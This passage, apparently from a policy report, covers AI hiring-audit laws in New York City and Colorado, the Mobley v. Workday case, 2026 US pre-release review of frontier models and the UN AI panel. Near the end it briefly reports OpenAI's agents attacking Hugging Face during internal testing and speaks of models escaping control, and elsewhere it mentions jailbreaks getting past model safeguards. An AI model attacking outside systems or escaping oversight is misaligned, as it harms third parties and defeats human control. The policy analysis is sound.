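The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. Suppose that 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and that the tool advances 60 of the men and 33 of the women:

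- men's selection rate: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- women's selection rate: 33 ÷ 150 = 22%
- women's impact ratio: 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.73 would fail that test, but Local Law 144 only requires the employer to disclose the ratio and sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to notify people about AI and prohibited its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

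The ratio can be badly wrong when applicants don't give their sex or race. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 33 ÷ 200, or 16.5%, and their impact ratio would drop to 0.55. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.38. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) did this calculation for real audits, 83% of which lacked the sex or race of some applicants. It found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to one group, and 28% on the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants.

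For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may not be the employer's cutoff. If 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups' rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of those are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. For example, ten employers might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 of each, and the tenth advances 50 men but only 20 women. The pooled ratio is 0.94, and the tenth employer can post it even though its own ratio is 0.4. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. Some audits used no real applicants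 at all. In at least one, the auditor used a random-number generator to give invented applicants scores, which can't show anything about how the tool treats people.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit and 13 with a notice; 11 had both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

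These numbers suggest mass disobedience but don't prove it. An employer may have no audit because it doesn't use such a tool or has decided that its tool isn't covered. Suppose two employers buy the same program. One gives the program's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and experience 30%. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other factor. The other gives the score 35%, the interview 35% and experience 30%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so this employer needs no audit as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule other evidence. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights.

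Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. The study is limited because its sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and because students who never applied couldn't see notices that employers send after an application. Still, if trained students can't find an audit in half an hour, most applicants won't either.

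The law also gives employers with bad results a reason to hide them. Suppose that publishing a low impact ratio creates a 10% chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case, an expected cost of $1 million. A full year of maximum fines for one violation comes to little more than half that, and the employer may never have to pay them. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low, so the published audits probably overrepresent good results.

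By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than half of these audits (53%) had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is a share of audits, while nine in 386 is a share of ratios, so the two figures could be consistent. For example, if each audit contained 25 ratios and 61 of the 116 audits had a single low one, about 2% of all the ratios would be low.

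### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints, a weak basis for enforcement because applicants rarely know that a tool has screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

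The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It will train staff, write down its procedures and make sure complaints reach it. It will also interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This last change is probably the most useful, because it could show how much weight an employer really gives a score. Better checks of posted audits would cover only employers that have already chosen to post one.

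The decision to regulate deployers is probably not the only cause of these results. A law on vendors would also have failed if the city had lost most of the complaints. But there are far fewer vendors than employers, and a regulator could ask each vendor for a list of its customers, which would make it much easier to find out which employers use which tools.

### Colorado's act of 2024

Colorado's 2024 act would have required both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Reasonable care is the standard in ordinary negligence cases, but the attorney general could have enforced the act before anybody proved an injury. If a company had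 taken the steps listed in the act, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

If a hotel chain with 300 employees had bought a tool to rank applicants, the 2024 act would have required the vendor to tell the chain what the tool was for, what kinds of data it was trained on, how the vendor had tested it for discrimination and where it might fail. The chain would have needed a written risk-management programme, a yearly impact assessment and another assessment within 90 days of any substantial change to the tool. It would have had to give rejected applicants the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with a human reviewer if technically feasible. If either company discovered that the tool had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

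The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and the yearly assessments, provided they used the system as intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on the developer's assessment. This division was sensible because it left the analysis to the developer, which could do it, and kept small firms responsible for treating applicants fairly.

### How Colorado replaced it

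Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Businesses objected to its breadth, cost and uncertain requirements, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. That December, President Trump signed an order opposing state AI laws and citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of their faults.

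The developer xAI then challenged the act in federal court. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while the state prepared its replacement. On 14 May, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act and replaced it with a narrower law. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for the bill. Its sponsors included Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the original act.

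The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but it can't be the main explanation. The governor's doubts and the complaints from business came earlier, and legislators had postponed the act and begun trying to revise it long before the court's order.

The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps some of the old duties and removes the most demanding ones:

| | 2024 act (repealed) | 2026 law |
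|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No new duty of care; existing discrimination law applies |
| What the developer tells the deployer | Uses, training data, limits, tests for discrimination | Uses, training data, known limits and risks, instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Deployer's risk programme | Required | Not required |
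| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | Not required |
| Notice to the person affected | Before the decision, with reasons if it goes against them | Before the decision, with the tool's role explained within 30 days if it goes against them |
| Appeal to a person | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) highlights the removal of the affirmative duty to prevent discrimination. Under the new law, the hotel chain no longer has to look for bias in its tool, but it can still lose a discrimination case if the bias is there. The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure, though the law also includes a right to human review that is stronger on paper than New York City's. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply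 default to the tool's answer. How often these reviews happen will depend on what counts as "commercially reasonable", and a chain with thousands of rejections will want a reading that requires fewer of them.

The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge could delay it. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of one employee's time. New York City's experience suggests that this is too little for a law that covers employers, landlords, lenders and schools across the state.

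### Mobley v. Workday

Neither the New York City law nor Colorado's new duties let a rejected applicant sue. Derek Mobley's case against Workday relies on older federal laws against discrimination. Those laws were written mainly for employers, and Mobley didn't allege that Workday was one, so he had to argue on other grounds that they covered the software company.

After the court dismissed his first complaint, he argued in a second that Workday was either an employment agency or an agent of the employers. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge rejected the first theory because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates for employers. She accepted the second because employers had plausibly let Workday decide whom to advance and whom to reject. On this reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheet software isn't an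 agent of an employer who uses it to sort applicants, because the software only carries out the employer's instructions.

In May 2025 the judge let Mobley's age discrimination claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions of people. They applied to many employers for many jobs, which would normally make a joint case difficult. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the judge found Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" in Workday's use of its recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The decision was preliminary and the bar was low, and Workday can ask the court to reconsider it once there is more evidence.

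The ruling lets an applicant rejected by a hundred employers bring one case against the vendor, whose records may show a pattern across all the rejections. If only employers had duties, the applicant would need a hundred cases, each about one decision and too small to reveal a pattern.

Workday also argued that California's discrimination law didn't protect people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere. In June 2026 the judge let claims under that law proceed because the alleged discrimination took place at Workday's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). If that reasoning stands, California could regulate how a Californian vendor screens people across the country, which New York City did not have the power to do.

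However, the agent theory depends on how much of the decision the employer hands over, so a vendor can reduce its risk by calling each score a suggestion and telling employers to decide for themselves. If employers then follow every suggestion, the applicant is no better off and has a weaker case against the vendor.

### Whether vendors changed their tools

Duties on deployers can put market pressure on developers, because an employer that needs an audit will prefer a vendor that can supply one. There are signs of this in New York City. One month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports. Five came from vendors, which had no duty to publish anything. Some employers later posted the same report that their vendor had posted.

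A vendor that publishes an audit voluntarily may do so mainly to sell its product. Gerchick and colleagues quote one vendor's claim that its audit had kept its screening features free from "any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result "clear" in green.

There is much less evidence about what vendors build. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed from one year to the next. A better impact ratio might mean that the vendor had fixed the tool, or only that the auditor had used different data. Comparing the tools that vendors sell in New York City with those they sell elsewhere would be a more useful test, but nobody has done it.

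One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The change may have helped or hurt applicants, depending on how fair the employer's human recruiters are, and no law requires an audit of those recruiters.

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so it can't settle the matter. The 2026 law may provide better evidence, since developers will have to keep records of each version and tell deployers about material updates, and rejected applicants will be able to ask which version assessed them. But developers only have to disclose the limits and risks they know about. A developer that never tests its tool for racial bias will have little to report, so the law may discourage testing. Failing to test would have been much harder to defend under the 2024 act's duty of care.

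### What small firms can inspect

The auditor an employer hires usually has no more access to the vendor's training data and code than the employer does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) criticises New York City's rules for leaving auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A small employer, such as a restaurant with twelve employees, can hardly make a vendor settle these questions.

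Small firms also have too few applicants to detect bias on their own. Suppose that 20 men and 20 women apply, and the tool advances ten men and eight women. The women's impact ratio is 0.8. If the tool had advanced seven women, the ratio would be 0.7, and if it had advanced nine, 0.9. A single applicant can decide whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the tool is biased. The vendor can get a meaningful figure by combining results from thousands of employers, but will miss problems caused by how one employer uses the tool.

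This is a strong objection to making every deployer test for bias, but a much weaker one to the other duties. The restaurant doesn't need to understand the model to tell applicants that it uses software, read the résumés of people who complain, or pass their complaints on to the vendor.

### Contracts that move the risk

A vendor with more bargaining power than the employer can use its contract to make the employer reimburse any damages a court orders the vendor to pay if the tool discriminates. The vendor then has less reason to fix the tool. Local Law 144 does not address these clauses, but Colorado's new law voids them where they would protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own part in discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of this change.

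Colorado also tells courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the hotel chain 30%. The vendor owes $70,000 and can't use the contract to recover that amount from the chain. But if the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may get only $30,000, because the new law doesn't itself make either company responsible for the other's share.

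The ban on these clauses exempts a developer that gave the deployer the required documents if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended or advertised. That is fair when an employer uses a shift-scheduling tool to choose whom to hire. But it also encourages developers to describe the intended uses of their products as narrowly as they can, much as the EU's Act encourages sellers of general software to forbid high-risk uses. Courts will have to look at how a developer actually marketed its tool, and Colorado's wording allows them to.

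### Harm that no deployer can prevent

The laws in this section cover decisions about individuals and do not protect against harm that starts at the developer, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, is a partial answer to this objection. A hospital can't stop a model from escaping, but it can keep backups offline, fix known weaknesses in its software and practise working without its computers. These precautions would limit the damage whether an attack came from criminals or an AI system, so the hospital doesn't have to know in advance which it will face. They are worth requiring even if nobody agrees on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

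Duties on deployers work less well as the danger grows. Offline backups help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but they don't protect anyone from a new disease designed with a model's help. Against such dangers, the precaution has to come before any deployer receives the model, and often before the developer has finished testing it.

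## US federal review of models before release in 2026

In 2026 the US government began asking to examine the most capable AI models before developers released them, mainly because it was worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

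The first was a set of classified tests of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The second was a "voluntary framework" under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

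Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public then waits, so the whole process can take much longer than a month. It also disclaims any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", which industry had worried about. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand after calls from technology leaders.

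### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, using export-control law to require a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

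According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic, the developer, replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

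The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown explains that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it did not count remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill to let Commerce regulate remote access was still before Congress, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

On 26 June, Commerce allowed some US organisations that defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on a protocol for such cases, and Commerce may reimpose the controls, according to DW.

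Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked a US developer to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to around 20 companies. It released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

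### Why critics call this licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had made the same argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June.

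The White House rejects this description. After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest with the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official accurately described what the order requires, and OpenAI itself called its limited release voluntary.

A developer deciding whether to refuse review will consider the consequences as well as the law. Suppose a two-week delay costs it $100 million and a forced withdrawal costs $500 million. Refusing then has the higher expected cost if it raises the chance of withdrawal by more than 20 percentage points. Executives seem to have made a similar calculation. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), they said bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if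 a safety problem came to light later.

Conner is right about the pressure, but federal review gives developers less protection than a licence would. A licence normally remains valid until the authority revokes it by a set procedure. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the model was still recalled soon afterwards.

### What the government has kept secret

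The administration finished the framework by 1 August. It went over the contents with AI companies three days later but did not plan to publish them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part.

A nonprofit went to court for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis, as Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages altogether. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's letter on a small news site, describes them:

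- the framework itself, seven pages long;
- a draft executive order from May, which the government treats as the record on legal authority;
- 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access.

The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and, for the framework and the draft order, the privacy of internal deliberations. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the fact that the government went over the framework with the companies.

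Some secrecy is reasonable. If a hacking test were published, attackers would learn what to try and developers could train their models to pass it. The need for secrecy is much less clear for the maximum length of a review, the grounds for objecting to a release and the legal basis. Rival companies and the public need this information to judge whether officials treat every developer alike.

### What a regulator must be able to do

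A public authority that decides which products may be sold needs five abilities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has all five for new medicines, which makes it a useful comparison.

| Ability | New medicines | AI models under the 2026 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain access | A company can't sell the medicine until it submits its evidence | A developer may decline |
| Test | Specialists check the company's trials and can inspect its factories | Agencies run classified hacking tests; a civilian institute tests by agreement |
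| Decide by stated criteria | The law requires evidence that the medicine is safe and works | A classified threshold determines coverage; no public standard for release |
| Give reasons | The FDA lists the faults in writing when it refuses approval | The order requires none |
| Hear appeals | The company can ask for a hearing and then go to court | The order provides no appeal |

Access to models has been good so far because the leading developers have cooperated. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines to cooperate. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power to demand access.

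The US Commerce Department tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The British government's AI Security Institute does similar work, and neither institute can block a release.

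CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which the centrist think tank Third Way considers too small for reliable and systematic testing. By comparison, the FDA charges more than $4 million for one full new drug application, and the British institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The order put security agencies in charge of the new review instead of CAISI. The NSA knows far more about hacking than a standards office does, but its work is mostly secret. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

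Testing also has to inform the decision. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none found a method that unlocked its hacking abilities broadly. Commerce then acted on an outside report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). It isn't clear whether anyone consulted the people who had tested the model.

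De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes checking whether outsiders can say what makes a model covered. They can't, and people familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that developers and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" hacking ability differently. Even a clear threshold would only identify which models to examine. The order contains no standard for deciding that a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release in the industry. If no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, a workable standard has to state how much more help a model may give an attacker than is already available.

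The June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. The company received only spoken evidence, which made it hard to dispute the decision or fix the fault. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Export-control law exempts the department from most of the usual court review of agency decisions, and the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

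Appeals matter because even good tests flag some safe models. Suppose the government reviews 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and its tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, the tests would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year, so half the developers whose models were held back would be right to object.

### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early and influential case for giving regulators such powers. It identified three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Released models are hard to keep from causing harm, because users find ways around their safeguards. Models also spread quickly through theft or publication, and nobody can recall them afterward.

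From this they concluded that regulators need to act early. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and an authority that could enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release or even the development of frontier models. The standards would cover risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny and monitoring afterwards. They also warned that licensing could slow innovation and protect established companies.

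Events have given clearer evidence for the second problem than for the remedy. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find general ways around any model's safeguards. But Commerce was able to recall Fable 5 after release because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Licensing is therefore most valuable for models that people can download.

Drug regulation shows what review before sale can achieve. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking its maker for better evidence, while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Releasing a model first to trusted partners resembles a clinical trial, which starts with a few people.

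The comparison with drug approval fails in several places. A trial tests a medicine for a particular illness, while a general-purpose model has no particular use to test. An approved medicine stays the same, but developers alter models constantly and replace them within months. An ordinary FDA review, by contrast, takes about ten months or more. People also search for new ways to jailbreak models, whereas a medicine's side effects occur without anyone trying to cause them. Finally, a model's hacking ability adds less danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but a medicine is no safer because another company sells one just like it.

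Aviation is a closer comparison in one way, since regulators certify aircraft designs against published technical standards. But decades of crash investigations shaped those standards, and AI has nothing comparable yet. Aircraft also do much the same job for every airline, while an AI model can have many different uses. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order nonetheless provides the foundation for a mandatory system: a government benchmark for measuring when a model has become dangerous. The benchmark could work for hacking, where testers can check whether an attack succeeded. It is less promising for biological weapons, because nobody can safely test whether one works.

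### Expertise, capture and political misuse

The government lacks expertise partly because it lacks money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear how agencies will pay for the new work. The Brennan Center (2026) adds that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which helps run the process, has lost about a third of its staff. Fees could solve the budget problem, as they do at the FDA. Hiring is harder to fix because developers pay much more. However, the government knows things about foreign hackers that no developer can learn by itself.

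A regulator funded by industry may come to serve the companies it supervises, a problem known as capture. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. A Lawfare podcast compared the idea to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers, and discussed whether foreign governments would trust such a body. A warning comes from aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Companies can pay for reviews without choosing or employing the reviewers, and publishing the results would make excessive leniency easier to spot.

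The most serious objection to the current arrangement is that it could be misused politically. Conner points out that the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while a favoured rival released its own. Both cases are hypothetical, but the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company had motivated the June action. The James Madison Institute, whose politics are very different from Conner's, also expects any control point to become a political tool for whoever holds office.

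Declining to create a regulator, as opponents who want no control point would do, doesn't remove the government's power to restrict a model. The June action needed only an old export law and a letter, not a licensing system. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. These limits would make misuse more visible and easier to reverse, though a court might take longer to rule than a model stays on the market.

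### Delay and the protection of large firms

Delaying a new model's release costs only the value it would add over older models, because customers keep using those in the meantime. Suppose a new model is worth $10 million a day more than the one it replaces. A 30-day review then costs $300 million. If one reviewed model in 100 would otherwise cause $100 billion of harm, and the review prevents half of these disasters, the expected benefit is $500 million per model and the delay is worthwhile. If the rate is one in 1,000, the expected benefit is $50 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. People who disagree about delay often disagree mainly about this probability.

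Unpredictable delays do more damage than scheduled ones because a business can plan for a fixed month's delay but not for a model's sudden withdrawal. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, warns that each unexpected pause pushes users towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable, and concludes that the US needs a proper oversight body. According to DW, OpenAI accepted the delay to GPT-5.6 but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". A statutory deadline would address much of this complaint if the regulator had enough staff to meet it.

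Licensing can also protect large firms, because they can afford lawyers and a month without sales. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a related worry that burdensome licences would discourage experiments. They propose regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. The 2026 framework mostly avoids burdening small developers. According to Ramkumar, it is likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it. The framework favours the trusted partners, which can use a new model to repair their software weeks before competitors can.

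The framework also exempts US models that anyone can download. This helps smaller firms that build on these models, but it makes little sense for safety, since downloaded copies can't be recalled. The framework wasn't designed for Chinese open models either (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exemption is defensible only while open models remain well behind closed ones in hacking ability.

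### What developers did differently

Federal review most clearly affected when the public could use the models. The Commerce letter made Fable 5 unavailable to the public for 19 days. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch. Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI had planned an open release, so the government's request almost certainly caused the delay. Few other rules and promises in this field have such direct evidence of an effect.

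It is much less certain that the review made the models safer. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 while the controls were in force, very likely sooner than it would have without them, but it disputes that the fault was serious. The delay to GPT-5.6 reduced risk only if officials or the first 20 companies found faults that OpenAI then fixed, or if those companies used the time to strengthen their own defences. Outsiders can't check whether either happened, because the framework and the partners' identities are secret.

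Other practices predate the order. Developers had shared models with the government since 2024, and Anthropic chose a limited release for Mythos in April 2026. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes how officials have since taken over the selection of first users from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Review before release can also come too late. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing experimental models internally. The framework lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but its access period is tied to a planned release, and a model can escape before its release is planned.

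### Washington or the states

The federal government is the natural place for this kind of review, because it holds the classified information about foreign hackers and because developers sell the same model across the country. If several states could each block a release, a nationwide release would have to wait for the slowest. Disclosure duties don't raise the same problem, because a developer can usually send much the same document to several authorities with little extra work.

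The Trump administration has tried to displace state AI laws. An order signed in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block, in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, expected that deadline to show how far the policy would reach. The Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act. A bipartisan draft bill would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, which takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The June order doesn't mention state laws.

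The laws of California, New York and Illinois still stood in early December 2026. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argues that strong federal AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need the president's signature. A bill that only removes the state laws now looks unlikely to pass, while one that replaces them with strict federal duties could be vetoed. If neither becomes law, the states' rules will remain the main public duties on frontier developers in the United States. That is a good reason not to override them yet, because the federal framework has no published duties to replace them.

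## International scientific bodies: the UN panel and the alternatives

Few governments could run a review like the American one, because most of the leading models, and the computers that train them, are in the United States or China. An international scientific body could give every other country a common account of what the models can do and how dangerous they are. The United Nations created such a panel in 2025. The panel can't demand anything from developers or governments, so its influence depends on how much they trust it.

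### What most governments can't find out alone

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains in its preliminary report that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the results the companies choose to share. Laws in the EU and some US states require certain disclosures. But AI has no standard outside assessment like those for medicines and aircraft, so the public must mostly rely on developers' goodwill.

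Most countries don't have a leading developer of their own to question. According to the panel, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up.

It would be wasteful for each country to build this expertise separately. If 50 countries each built an institute like Britain's, at about £66 million a year, they would spend £3.3 billion a year, largely on testing the same few models. Sharing one institute would cost each country about £1.3 million a year. This is a good argument for a shared laboratory, but the UN panel is a cheaper and more modest group of experts who read and summarise existing research.

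### How the UN panel works

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. According to Minkara (2026), who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington, the body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion and concluded that governments needed a common factual basis. The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which sets the rules for who sits on the panel and what it may do.

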